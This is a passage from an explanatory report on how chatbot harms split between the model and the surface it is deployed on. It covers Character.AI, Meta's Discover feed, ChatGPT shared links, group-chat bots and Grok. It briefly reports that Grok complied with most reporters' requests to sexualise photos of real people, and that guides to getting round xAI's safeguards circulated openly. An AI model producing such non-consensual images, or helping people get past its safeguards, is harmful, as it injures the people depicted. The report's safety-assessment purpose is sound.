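| The directory recommends the poet | 1,000 | 1,000 | 205 |

Ten of the harmful conversations come from the model and would happen even with a harmless character. Adding the poet causes about eight more. Recommending him causes another 187, with the same model and character.

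Retraining the model, dropping the recommendation, or deleting the poet would each prevent most of the harm, because the recommendation is dangerous only if the poet is, and the poet is dangerous only if the model stays in character when a user is in danger. If the developer trained the model to break character in those cases, and the poet's rate fell to 1%, the total would be 15 even with the recommendation in place. With the model unchanged, dropping the recommendation would bring the total back to 18, and deleting the poet would bring it to ten. It would therefore be wrong to attribute 187 of the 205 to the directory and only ten to the model.

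Nobody has published the real rates for Character.AI, but Kieserman and colleagues found that characters on a list curated by the site had a median of about 20,000 interactions, compared with 469 for the others. The list may have made those characters popular, or the site may have listed them because they were already popular.

### The ban on open-ended chat for minors

In late October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended conversations with characters, and the ban took effect on 25 November. The company planned to let them make videos, stories and streams with characters instead. (Kieserman and colleagues describe a ban from the whole platform, but Lee and Joseph, as well as Blake and colleagues, describe a ban on open-ended chat.) For minors whom the company identifies, the ban removes the risk of a harmful conversation with any character, whoever wrote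 it, but also the comfort and much of the role-play that young people valued.

There appears to be no public test of how well the ban has held. Before it began, teenagers could get past the age limits by giving a false date of birth, and those who did would have kept their access unless the company found them by other means. The test with the supposed 12-year-old may predate the ban, so it does not show that the ban failed. Some teenagers may also have moved to similar sites with fewer rules, as Kieserman and colleagues feared would happen if Character.AI became much stricter. Vulnerable adults can still talk to every public character.

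Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after several lawsuits from families who claimed that their children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the site (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026)). In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said that it would keep the site open while it looked for a buyer and close it if none came forward. It expected to complete a sale by early December. The statement does not mention the restrictions on minors, which a new owner might want to relax.

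A buyer could also acquire what users have told their characters. According to Brinsa, the opening bid of $10 million covers the app, the accounts and the chats, and depends on a court order allowing the transfer of the chats without users' consent. The chats may include conversations that teenagers had before the ban. The company has reminded users that they can delete their accounts, but a teenager who left the site a year ago may not have heard about the sale.

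## Private chats that reach other people: feeds, shared links and group bots

Private chats can reach strangers through a bankruptcy sale, though this is unusual. They can also reach other people when a user presses a share button without understanding what it does, sends a friend a link that later appears in a search engine, or writes in a group where a bot passes messages to its operator. The model's answers may be harmless in each case, so testing its output would not reveal the exposure.

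### Meta AI's Discover feed

Meta's standalone Meta AI app launched in April 2025 with a public feed, Discover, where users could see and adapt each other's prompts. Meta (2025) said in its launch announcement that "nothing is shared to your feed unless you choose to post it". Conversations were private by default, unlike images on Midjourney. But by June the feed contained people's addresses and details of court cases, according to SiliconANGLE's *Users of new Meta AI app unknowingly make chatbot logs public* (2025).

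Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'* describes one user who wanted advice on bowel movements and another who asked whether a relative could be liable for an employer's unpaid taxes. A third added "keep this private" to posts that anyone could read. Reporters picked striking examples, so their articles don't show what share of the posts were posted by mistake.

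Users published a conversation by opening Meta's sharing dialog and choosing "Post to feed". The software developer Willison (2025) recorded the dialog's text in August in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*. According to that text, anyone could see the post, and users could instead send a link to specific people. Willison thought the wording was clear but acknowledged that Meta might have changed it recently. Meta told Engadget that posting took several steps and that it intended some friction.

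Critics explained the mistakes differently. Rachel Tobac, a security expert, argued that people do not expect a chatbot to have a social feed because other chatbots don't have one. Mozilla Foundation's *Meta* (2025), a petition, cited the lack of icons and other familiar signs of public sharing. Willison thought that among millions of users, some will always click without reading. A clearer screen would solve much of the problem Mozilla described, but if Willison is right, the mistakes would continue as long as the button existed.

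A post could also identify its author. The app required a username, and Meta said that sharing a prompt to the feed made the user's profile information public. According to CPO Magazine, the feed included voice recordings, some apparently of minors, and readers could at least sometimes open the poster's profile. A stranger might therefore hear a child describe a problem and then find the child's username and picture.

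In mid-June Meta added a warning that posted prompts were "public and visible to everyone" and that Meta might suggest them in its other apps. Engadget noticed that the warning seemed to appear only the first time someone shared. In July the Mozilla Foundation wrote that Meta had made a warning screen mandatory only briefly, and asked the company to notify people who had already posted. Users could hide all their past posts through a privacy menu, but only if they realised they had posted something.

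Meta later narrowed what the feed could contain. Text conversations had already become scarce there by mid-June. In the autumn, Meta announced that it would replace Discover with Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos (Gánem, 2025, *Meta Launches Short-Form AI-Generated Video Feed*). People can now post only AI-generated videos, and Meta says prompts are visible only to the user. This change also protects people who skip warnings.

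### ChatGPT conversations in search results

A shared link is a web address where other people can read a conversation. In mid-2025, the dialog for creating one in ChatGPT included an unticked box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with smaller text underneath that mentioned web searches. If the user ticked the box, search engines could index the page, and people without the link could find the conversation by searching for words in it.

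The magazine Fast Company found almost 4,500 such conversations in Google's results, some of them about mental health, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore*. The conversations did not name their users directly, but some contained details that could help a reader identify them (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*). They came from a tiny share of ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users at the time. But the figure covers only what reporters found through one search engine, and it includes chats from an unknown number of people who ticked the box on purpose.

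OpenAI at first defended the label as "sufficiently clear". By 3 August it had removed the option. Its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, conceded that the option gave people too many chances to share things by accident.

According to Willison, a user had to understand two things to make the choice properly. One was that a page with an address nobody could guess is still open to anyone who has the address. The other was that "web searches" meant Google and not the search box inside ChatGPT. Few people who want to show a chat to a friend also want it on Google, so a user could reasonably have assumed that the checkbox did something else.

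Some chats still appeared in search results after OpenAI removed the indexing option. PCMag, quoted in APH Networks' *After Backlash, ChatGPT Removes Option to Have Private Chats Indexed by Google*, found them through Bing and DuckDuckGo after they had disappeared from Google. OpenAI said it was working with the search engines to remove them.

ChatGPT still has shared links. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* says the company does not intend search engines to index them, but that "this does not make a link private". Anyone with a link created from a personal account can open and forward it. The user who created the link cannot limit it to named people or set an expiry date. They can delete it, but a recipient who has continued the conversation in their own account keeps a copy.

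Links from personal accounts show the conversation as it stood when the user created or last updated the link. In workspaces run by companies, schools or universities, only members can open a link, but the link can also show messages that the user adds later. If a student shares a chat about an essay with classmates and a week later writes in it about a panic attack, the classmates could read those messages too.

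### What a bot in a group chat can read

People in a group chat can expose each other without anyone pressing a share button. The host platform delivers group messages to the members' devices. If a bot is a member, the platform also delivers them to the integrator's server, which can store them. If the bot runs on another company's model, the integrator may also send them to that company. A member who trusts the messaging app may never have heard of either company.

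The platform's permissions determine whether the bot receives every message or only those that mention it or use one of its commands. Some bots have a good reason to read everything, such as those that remove spam or translate for a multilingual group, but a bot that only answers commands does not.

Chou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Bots can Snoop*, compared eight messaging services. Where a service officially supported bots, they built their own, added them to groups and recorded what the bots received. For the other services, they read the code of unofficial bots. They also checked for *end-to-end encryption*, which lets a chat's members read its messages but prevents the company that carries them from doing so.

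| Service | Messages a bot receives | Does the bot learn who wrote them? | End-to-end encryption with a bot present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | By default, only commands addressed to it and system messages | Yes | No |
| Discord | By default, only mentions; wider access needs Discord's approval | Yes | No |
| Slack | Only mentions under newer permissions; everything under older ones | Under newer permissions, only an identifier that does not lead directly to a profile | No |
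| LINE | Everything | Yes | No; adding a bot turns it off |
| Keybase | Only mentions and registered commands | Yes | Yes |
| WhatsApp, Signal, Viber | Everything, for unofficial bots | Yes | Yes, but the bot can read messages like any other member |

The table describes the services as of 2024 and does not cover Meta's own assistant in WhatsApp groups. It shows a conflict between privacy from the bot and privacy from the company running the service. Telegram and Discord can withhold messages from a bot because their servers can read them and pick out the relevant ones. A company that cannot read the messages cannot sort them this way. Keybase avoids the conflict by encrypting messages for the bot with a separate key, though the researchers found that its encryption lacks some newer protections against stolen keys.

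### How much more bots receive than they need

Chou and colleagues also used two sets of public messages to measure how many messages bots receive but don't need. One set contained 1.5 million Discord messages from 2019 and 2020. The researchers examined a single bot in it, which posted links to tutorials in a programming community when someone typed a command beginning "?go". Its code showed that it received every message along with the sender's name and account number. Only 580 of the group's 246,685 messages, or 0.24%, began with the command. The others included one in which a user had accidentally pasted an email address.

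In January 2022, the bot's developers moved to a newer type of command that limits the bot to messages meant for it. This is a single bot on a single server and may not be typical, but it shows how an ordinary, apparently well-meant tool can collect a whole community's conversation.

The other dataset covered Telegram from 2015 to 2019. Of 1,577 bots, 718 (45.5%) had their default privacy mode switched off and could read everything in their groups. About a third of these were in more than one group, and three were in more than 100. The operator of a bot in several groups can use a user's account number to link what she wrote in each. If a teenager used her real name in a school group and discussed her sexuality under a nickname in another, the operator of a bot in both could connect the two.

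Over the whole period, 42,508 of about 1.17 million users (3.6%) encountered the same one of these bots in at least two groups. The paper's abstract describes this share as the chance that a bot recognises a user who joins a new group, but that is a different measure. The figure also leaves out people who read without posting, and the rate in private groups could be quite different.

These figures measure what operators could collect, and most may never look at it. But Chou and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers posted a link in a group as bait and caught a bot's developer opening it.

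### Hiding messages from the bot

As a remedy, the team designed SnoopGuard, an encryption protocol that moves message sorting from the company's servers to the sender's phone.

1. Each bot registers a *trigger function*, a rule that returns 1 for messages the bot needs and 0 for all others. A link checker's rule would return 1 if a message contained a web address.
2. The sender's phone applies the rule before it sends a message.
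3. If the result is 1, the phone encrypts the message so that the bot can read it. If it is 0, the bot never gets the key.

SnoopGuard also hides the sender's identity from the bot. Many modern protocols arrange a group's encryption keys in a tree, with one leaf for each member and a shared key at the root. When a member refreshes her keys, the changes run from her leaf to the root, and this path identifies her. SnoopGuard puts all the people in one tree and shows the bot only its root. The bot can tell that somebody in the group wrote the message, but not who. For spam filters, which have to tell senders apart, the protocol can supply pseudonyms.

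The extra privacy takes some computing time. For a group of *n* people and *m* bots, the work of sending a message grows with log *n* + *m*, compared with log(*n* + *m*) in the standard protocol. With 50 people, 10 bots and logarithms to base 2, that is about 15.6 units, compared with 5.9 in the standard protocol. On a desktop computer, the prototype took about 10 milliseconds for a message to a group of this size, a delay nobody would notice.

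The trigger function is a weaker point. The bot's developer writes it, and a function that returns 1 for every message would restore the original problem unless someone rejected it. Hiding the account number doesn't help a user who mentions her own name. Some AI assistants also need to follow a whole conversation to judge when to speak, so a narrow rule wouldn't work for them.

### AI assistants as group members

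ChatGPT's group chats worked this way. OpenAI began testing them in four countries on 13 November 2025 and announced a week later that it would extend them worldwide. A user could invite up to 20 people with a link. ChatGPT followed the discussion and decided when to reply, so it had to process messages not addressed to it. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) mentions another company, Continua, that was also working on a bot for group chats.

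OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) describes several protections. ChatGPT did not use memories from a person's private chats in a group, so it could not repeat them to other members, and it did not form new memories from the group. Everyone had to accept an invitation, could see who else was there and could leave. If a member was under 18, ChatGPT reduced sensitive content for the whole group. Parents could also turn group chats off.

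These defaults were sensible but had gaps. When a user added someone to an existing chat, ChatGPT copied the conversation into a new group. The original stayed private, but the newcomer could presumably read whatever the user had written before the invitation. Any member could also pass on the invitation link, perhaps to an adult whom a teenager in the group had never met. The content protection limited what ChatGPT wrote, and would not have stopped that adult from writing to the teenager. It also depended on OpenAI knowing the teenager's age. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* explains that the company now applies teen settings to eligible accounts that it predicts belong to minors.

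OpenAI stopped people from creating or joining group chats on 9 July 2026 to simplify the product, according to its notice *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. In a later version of the notice, OpenAI says existing groups are read-only in the UK, while members elsewhere can keep writing for now. Members can still read old messages, files and pictures, including any that a teenager regrets sending.

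Webwise, an Irish internet safety service, explains that a user can add Meta AI to an existing WhatsApp group like any other participant and then address it as @MetaAI. One person can therefore bring a bot into a conversation that the other members joined when it included only people.

It is unclear how much of the conversation Meta AI then receives. According to a WhatsApp help page found by the fact-checking site Factly, Meta receives only messages that mention the bot or that someone deliberately shares with it. But longform.social reports that Meta refers to "relevant messages" without specifying how many. Even under the narrower rule, a member could share a friend's message with the bot and ask what to reply without the friend knowing.

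WhatsApp says that when a feature uses people's personal messages, a technology called Private Processing lets Meta AI respond without Meta or WhatsApp being able to read the messages. But Meta has said that encryption does not cover questions people ask the bot directly, even in WhatsApp, according to City AM's *Inside the privacy risks of Meta’s new AI app*.

Members who object can turn on Advanced Chat Privacy, which disables some Meta AI features in a chat and is off by default, as *What WhatsApp’s “Advanced Chat Privacy” Really Does* explains. EFF, the American digital rights group that wrote the guide, advises administrators to restrict who can edit a group's settings, because otherwise another member can turn the feature off.

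### What people tell chatbots

*Trust No Bot*, an early study by Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), gives some idea of what such leaks can contain. It used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Users had agreed to share these chats in return for free access. The researchers sampled 5,000 English conversations, no more than one from each internet address. They used commercial software to find identifying details, such as names and email addresses, and GPT-4 to label sensitive topics.

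Detection software flagged identifying details in over 70% of the queries, and almost 15% mentioned a sensitive matter that such software does not look for, such as sexual preferences or drug use. The 70% figure overstates the danger because it includes names of organisations and fictional characters, and because the software mistook some computer code for web addresses. The 15% figure better reflects how many queries would cause harm if leaked, though free access may have attracted people with unusually sensitive requests. People now use chatbots for more purposes than in 2024, so neither figure is a good estimate for today.

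Identifying details also appeared in 48% of translation requests, where a designer might not expect them. People who wanted help with a reply often pasted in private emails and text messages, so a leaked chat can also expose the other person in the exchange.

For comparison, the researchers examined 1,000 conversations that people had chosen to share publicly. Most of these queries also contained similar types of identifying details. People apparently do not notice names in a chat or do not remove them before sharing it. Software that removed names automatically would help, but it would leave in details about sexual preferences and drug use.

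### Why exposure costs some people more

One WildChat user wrote of feeling lonely while their parents were going through a divorce. The message contains no name, and a stranger who found it through a search engine could do little with it, but a classmate who knew about the divorce might recognise the writer. Removing names therefore protects teenagers less than it seems to, because the readers who matter most to them already know details of their lives. A 14-year-old whose embarrassing question becomes public also has to sit in a classroom with the people who saw it, whereas an adult can often avoid them.

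A public post can also lead a predator to a lonely child, as the introductions on Character.AI's Discord server could.

People in a crisis may not consider who can read what they write, and finding out later that others have read it could deepen the crisis or discourage them from asking for help again. A woman planning to leave a violent partner may be in danger if he sees her messages in a family group or a relative forwards him the link.

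The reporting on Discover and on ChatGPT's links shows that sensitive chats became public, but gives little evidence of what happened to the people afterwards. There is still a case for precautions. Companies already use software to recognise messages about suicide and offer a helpline, and the same software could keep those conversations out of public feeds. For links, asking users to confirm a second time before sharing would be better than a ban, because a teenager may find it easier to show a friend the chat than to explain what is wrong.

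## How to tell model risk from surface risk

Common Sense Media found similar faults in Meta AI across four apps, which suggests that the model or Meta's instructions caused most of them. People who accidentally published their chats on Meta's Discover feed would have been just as exposed however good the answers were, so the surface caused that harm. When Grok altered photographs to undress people, the harm came from both the model, which made the pictures, and the surface, where Grok's account posted them under the victim's own photograph. In cases like this, it is hard to tell how much of the harm each caused or which to fix first.

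### The argument that safety is not a model property

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes the best-known case against concentrating on the model. It argues that, with a few exceptions, looking at a model alone cannot answer questions about AI safety. The argument has four steps.

1. The same output can be harmless or harmful, depending on what someone does with it. A phishing email, which tricks people into opening a malicious link, can read exactly like an ordinary email about a deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link.
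2. The model does not see that part. Whoever asks for the email can leave out the web page and the reason for wanting it.
3. Without this information, the model has to treat similar requests alike. If it refuses them all, it fails honest users, such as marketers. If it accepts them all, it helps criminals.
4. Better training can't solve this problem, because criminals don't need to break the model's safeguards to misuse it. The main defences therefore belong where attackers use the output. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

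Narayanan and Kapoor also favour reviewing accounts after the fact, because a person's intent is easier to judge from hundreds of requests than from one.

They limit the argument mainly to misuse. They want models to refuse to make CSAM, which is wrong however it is used. They also set aside harm from relying on a model's bad medical or legal advice, and agree that studying models makes sense there. These limits matter for vulnerable users because a teenager who asks a chatbot for help with self-harm is not misusing it, so the argument hardly applies to her.

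Sexualised edits are a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed non-consensual intimate images as another exception, but a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person depicted agreed. It can only prevent such images by refusing to make any intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the correction but still consider that refusal worthwhile, because it burdens honest users far less than refusing to write emails would.

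The second step is weaker on social platforms than in a private app because the integrator decides how much context to pass on. When a man replied to a woman's photograph and told @Grok to undress her, the thread showed that the request and the photograph came from different accounts. xAI could have used that fact to block the edit. He could still have saved the photograph and uploaded it to a private app, where that information would be missing.

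In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, the AI policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the model and sometimes in the wider system or its context. O'Keefe thinks that choosing well takes skill and that blanket statements ruling out either option don't help.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor say that harm depends on context, and O'Keefe says that the model can still be a good place to prevent it. Both can be right, just as the danger of a medicine depends on the dose and the patient, but regulators still test the medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor don't dismiss work on models, but they want the defences against misuse to be "primarily" outside the model, whereas O'Keefe would decide case by case. O'Keefe's approach suits chatbots and image tools better because their harms vary widely.

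### Upstream and downstream safety

Safety engineers McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) make a related distinction in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. *Upstream* safety is work on what a general-purpose model can do in any setting, such as explain how to make a bomb. *Downstream* safety is the older practice of assessing a whole system where people use it. In their example, a humanoid robot in a care home may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit its force. In a factory, the people most at risk are maintenance staff, who need to be able to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

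Engineers can try to assess a component without knowing its use, but McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult. An electric car might have a motor for each wheel or a single one on the rear axle, and an engineer who doesn't know which has to analyse every arrangement. A model that other companies can put into any app or chat server presents the same difficulty on a larger scale.

McDermid and colleagues want upstream testing and downstream analysis to inform each other. Upstream tests can reveal how a model tends to fail, and downstream analysis can establish what that failure would do in a particular setting. Attackers sometimes get past a model's safeguards in tens of per cent of attempts, while engineers in other fields may aim for one failure in a million operations. Whether the model's failure rate is acceptable depends on the context. For example, a gory picture from an image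 bot would be seen by one person in a private app, but might be seen by several hundred in a busy channel.

They also warn about *common mode failures*, in which several parts of a system fail in the same way at the same time. If a chat server used one model both to write replies and to moderate them, wording that misled the bot would probably mislead the moderator too. The server would then have less protection than two independent safeguards would give it.

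### A swap test

A *swap test* separates model risk from surface risk. The tester runs the same model on different surfaces, then different models on the same surface, and counts the same kind of harm each time. With two models and two surfaces, the test needs all four combinations.

Suppose a company offers an image bot with either a strict or a weak filter, in either a private app or a public chat room. The filter counts as part of the model here because it checks pictures the same way wherever the bot runs. These invented figures give the number of harmful exposures per 1,000 sessions, where one exposure is one person seeing one harmful picture.

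| | Private app | Public room |
|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | 1 | 6 |
| Weak filter | 10 | 60 |

Moving from the private app to the public room adds 5 exposures with the strict filter (6 − 1) but 50 with the weak one (60 − 10). Someone who tested only the strict filter would conclude that the public room hardly matters.

The two effects multiply. The public room multiplies exposures by 6 and the weak filter multiplies them by 10, so together they raise exposures from 1 to 60. We would expect this if the filter determines how many harmful pictures the bot makes and the room determines how many people see each one. If the effects simply added up, the public room would add 5 exposures and the weak filter would add 9, for a total of 1 + 5 + 9 = 15.

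The worst combination has 59 more exposures than the best. How many of them belong to the surface depends on which change comes first.

- If the company opens the room first and then weakens the filter, the surface adds 5 and the model adds 54.
- If it weakens the filter first and then opens the room, the model adds 9 and the surface adds 50.

Neither order is more correct, so a fair method is to average the two results. The surface then gets (5 + 50) / 2 = 27.5 exposures and the model gets (54 + 9) / 2 = 31.5, which add up to 59. Game theorists call this average the *Shapley value*.

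The average is a way to divide responsibility, but it is a poor guide to what to fix. A company with a weak filter and a public room could prevent 54 of its 60 exposures by tightening the filter, or 50 by making the tool private. Either fix alone would prevent most of the exposures, and mostly the same ones. A company that already has the strict filter can gain little more by improving the model, but it could still prevent 5 of its 6 exposures by making the tool private.

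Some harms do not multiply in this way. Suppose the public room also leads to four unwanted private messages per 1,000 sessions, whichever filter the bot uses. The totals for the public room become 10 and 64. Even a filter that blocked every harmful picture would leave the four messages.

### How the choice of models and surfaces affects the result

The result also depends on which models and surfaces the tester picks. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a large grid of this kind from medicine, in which 34 models answered 200 radiology questions under six "deployment conditions". These conditions differed in the information the model received with each question, so they are not deployment surfaces in the sense used here, but the arithmetic is similar.

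The condition accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, meaning wrong answers that could lead to serious harm if a doctor acted on them. The model's family, such as Llama or Qwen, accounted for 8%, and the interaction between family and condition for 4%. The remaining 43% includes differences between models of the same family, such as their size, so the choice of model could account for more of the variation than family alone.

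In two of the six conditions, the models also received an explanation that clinicians had written with the right answer in mind, which models don't get in practice. One of the two versions had a distracting sentence added. With the plain explanation, high-risk errors fell to 2.6%, from 12.0% with the question alone. The rate stayed between 9.6% and 12.0% in the other four conditions, so the condition would have mattered much less without the clinicians' help. Similarly, a tester who compared a well-moderated school server with the worst server on Discord could make almost any model seem unimportant.

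### The test on real cases

Nobody appears to have published results for all four combinations for an AI tool on a social platform. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times* comes closest. In January 2026, nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other to the Grok chatbot and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. Grok complied with 45 of the 55 requests in the first batch, including 31 where the reporters had warned it that the person shown was especially vulnerable. In a second batch later that month, it complied with 29 of 43. With so few requests, the drop could easily be due to chance.

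By then @Grok's public account had stopped producing such pictures in great numbers, so the private chatbot was more likely to make them, though anything @Grok did make would have reached more people. The difference can't be attributed to the surface alone, because xAI had also added safeguards to the public account. The effect of the model is clearer. Reuters put identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three refused every time, while Grok's private chatbot produced a picture most of the time.

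The other cases offer only parts of a swap test.

- Midjourney users change only the surface when they move from Discord to the website, which removes the chat room but not the public gallery.
- Snap's switch to Google's technology for some of My AI's features would have been a good opportunity to test the model's influence, but no results from before and after the change appear to be public.
- Common Sense Media's tests of Meta AI covered four apps but no second model.
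- Character.AI and Replika differ in both the model and the surface, so comparing them cannot separate the two influences.
- OpenAI changed only the surface when it removed the option to make shared chats searchable.

### Which harms a better model could prevent

The harms fall into three groups, according to what could have prevented them.

| Harm | Could a better model prevent it? | Could a different surface prevent it? |
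|---|---|---|
| A stranger's private message to a teenager | No | Yes |
| A sexualised edit posted in public | Yes | Yes, but someone could still make the picture elsewhere |
| Bad advice in a private chat during a crisis | Yes | Only partly |

No change to an image model would stop one person from writing to another, or stop members from insulting each other, which is common on community servers without any AI. *Differences in the Toxic Language of Cross-Platform Communities* (Singh, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2024) compared 15 communities that each had both a Reddit forum and a Discord server. It used software to classify sentences as toxic and found significantly more toxicity on Discord overall. Stricter moderation on one platform could have removed more of the toxic comments there, so the study recalculated the rates as if every comment that moderators had deleted was toxic. Moderation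 still did not fully explain the difference. A bot placed in such a server adds its own risks to those that members already pose to each other.

When someone asks for a sexualised edit of a photograph, the model could refuse to make it, or the platform could stop the bot from editing photographs that other people have posted. The platform's rule would keep the fake picture from appearing under the victim's own post, but only the model's refusal would also apply in the private app. Using both makes sense, because each will sometimes fail.

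When a model gives bad advice in a private chat, the public setting can't be to blame because there is no audience. The host can still help by passing on the user's age or offering a helpline, but the model writes the reply. Such replies can also be hard for testers to recognise. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to health and money questions from three leading models of the time. Another AI model then rated the safety of each answer twice, once for a generic user and once for a person whose circumstances a professional had described. On a seven-point scale, the answers scored about 5 ("safe") for the generic user but 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable people.

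In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users could close this gap by mentioning their circumstances. They added up to five personal details to each question, and the answers still scored lower for vulnerable people than the generic rating suggested. The exact scores depend on the AI judge, which the researchers did not check against a large set of human ratings. The questions were about ordinary health and money problems, so the study is only indirect evidence about a crisis.

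### Making the comparison fair

If the same advice can be safe for one person and unsafe for another, a surface that attracts more vulnerable people will look worse even if it adds no danger. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice in 1 of every 1,000 sessions with most users, but in 20 of every 1,000 with highly vulnerable users. If highly vulnerable users account for 10% of sessions in a private app, the overall rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 per 1,000. If they account for 30% of sessions in a public chat room, the rate there is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.7 per 1,000. The chat room appears more than twice as dangerous, although moving a given user there would not change that user's risk.

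An analyst can correct for this by comparing similar users, or by recalculating the room's rate with the app's mix of users. But the correction does not excuse a platform from protecting the lonely teenagers its chat room attracts, whatever their reason for coming.

The communities that Singh and colleagues studied show how hard it is to find similar groups. The music community had 30.3 million subscribers on Reddit and about 22,900 members on Discord, with entirely different moderators. Sentences also averaged about 12 words on Reddit and 7 on Discord, so even the choice to count toxic sentences, rather than words or conversations, could affect the result.

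Random assignment would be fairer. Researchers should not put teenagers into a more dangerous setting, but a platform could study a new protection while introducing it. If Discord planned to restrict private messages further, it could start with a random half of its servers and compare the two halves' reports of unwanted contact. It would have to assign whole servers, because members of the same server affect each other. To compare versions of the model, testers can send the same requests to each at about the same time, as the Reuters reporters roughly did with the rival chatbots.

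Before each comparison, the tester also has to decide whether to count the filters and added instructions as part of the model or the surface. That choice can change which of the two a risk is attributed to, even though nothing changes for users.

### The case for fixing the model anyway

Even where the surface causes much of the harm, there are good reasons to start with the model. Fixing the model can protect people on every surface, including chat servers the developer has never heard of. If the rate of harmful output falls by 90%, the harm that depends on it should fall by about 90% in both private apps and public rooms. A host's fix covers only its own platform, and pictures move easily between platforms. For example, users posted links on X to pictures from Grok's website.

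When X restricted Grok's public image tools to paying users, the deepfake expert Henry Ajder told Fortune (2026) that the paywall was "a blunt instrument." He said it did not fix the underlying problem with Grok's alignment, since anyone could buy a month's subscription and keep using the tools.

A safer model also protects people nobody has identified as vulnerable, such as Thongbue Wongbandue, and people depicted in its output who have no account and no settings to change.

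The main objection, which Narayanan and Kapoor raise about emails, is that a model strict enough to prevent misuse will refuse many honest requests. This is a serious drawback when a teenager wants to write a dark story or ask about sex, but a much smaller one when a user wants a stranger's photograph altered to show her in underwear. Three of Grok's competitors already refused such requests.

Safeguards in the model also fail. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (June 2026) reported that guides to getting around xAI's restrictions were circulating openly. People can also download other image models, run them on their own computers and remove the safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an analysis which found that such openly released models add substantially to the risk of non-consensual intimate images. Someone determined to make a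 fake nude can therefore probably still do so, though it takes more effort than typing a reply under a photograph. Many of the people who used @Grok to do this around New Year 2026 seem to have been copying others in the thread, and a refusal would probably have stopped most of them.

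## How to assess the whole channel

Because some harms come from the model and others from the surface, a safety assessment has to examine both the model and every place where people use it.

In an invented example, a two-person studio runs an image bot on a community server for fans of a building game. The server has 20,000 members, mostly aged 13 to 17, and six volunteer moderators. Members describe a picture in the server's art room, and the bot posts it there. The studio is the integrator. It pays a large AI company for access to the image model, which that company has tested carefully. The studio now wants to add a "remix" button that would let any member alter any picture.

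### Three layers of evaluation

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide safety evaluation into three layers, each covering more of the context than the last. They borrowed this approach from safety engineering. Engineers used to test each part of a system separately and combine the results to assess the whole, but this works badly when people and software interact freely.

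- *Capability* evaluation tests the AI system and its technical parts, such as its outputs, training data and filters. On the game server, it would measure how often the bot draws gore on request and whether its filter blocks attempts to undress someone.
- *Human interaction* evaluation studies people as they use the system, including effects that appear only over time. It could reveal that many 13-year-olds don't realise strangers can see their pictures, or that they upload photographs of friends without asking.
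- *Systemic impact* evaluation examines the effects on the society, economy or community around the system. Here it might reveal that members use the bot to mock one another, or that six volunteers can't keep up with the pictures.

A stranger's private message fits best in the systemic layer, because human interaction evaluation focuses on how people deal with the AI, not with each other. Weidinger and colleagues mostly discuss much larger systems, but they also mention local ones, such as a clinic, so a chat server qualifies.

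Evaluators can work on the three layers in any order or all at once, but they have mostly worked on the first. Of the evaluations the team knew of up to October 2023, few covered human interaction or systemic impact. Three quarters of the evaluations tested text. Four evaluations tested audio, and none tested video. Those counts are three years old, and there are surely more audio and video tests now. But none of the safety categories that Egal and Taskin coded in their 2026 audit covered harm that another person does to a child, so the neglect of such harm seems to have lasted.

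### An assessment in seven steps

The layers describe what to look for, but a studio also needs a procedure.

1. List every place where people can reach the model.
2. Record the properties of each surface.
3. Trace the ways in which someone could come to harm.
4. Test each surface with accounts set to different ages.
5. Measure exposure, unwanted contact and time to removal.
6. Repeat the assessment before each major change.
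7. Name the person who approves the launch.

When the studio makes the list, it finds that its bot is not confined to the one room it had in mind. Members can also send the bot direct messages, the owners of 40 other servers have added it, and a gallery on the studio's website copies every picture. The studio also finds a forgotten test room where the filter is still on its least restrictive setting, and closes the room.

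The studio then fills in the six properties for each remaining surface.

| Property | Art room | Direct messages to the bot | Other servers | Website gallery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the pictures | All members | The user | Members of that server | Anyone |
| Who can contact the user | Any member, unless the user's settings prevent it | Nobody new | Members of that server | Anyone who looks up the username |
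| Who can change the bot's instructions | The studio | The studio | The studio and the server's owner | Nobody, as the bot doesn't run there |
| Are pictures public by default? | Yes | Yes, through the gallery | Yes, through the gallery | Yes |
| What the bot or site knows about age | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Who moderates | Six volunteers | Nobody | Varies | Nobody |

The table shows several faults before anyone runs a test. Pictures from direct messages end up in a public gallery that displays usernames and has no moderator. The host platform knows or estimates each member's age, but the bot treats a 13-year-old and an adult alike.

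### Tracing how harm could happen

For each kind of harm, the studio lists the events that would lead to it and who could interrupt them. One sequence begins with a harmless picture.

1. A 13-year-old asks for a drawing of her game character, and the bot posts it with her username.
2. An adult notices that she posts every day after school.
3. He sends her a friend request and praises the drawing.
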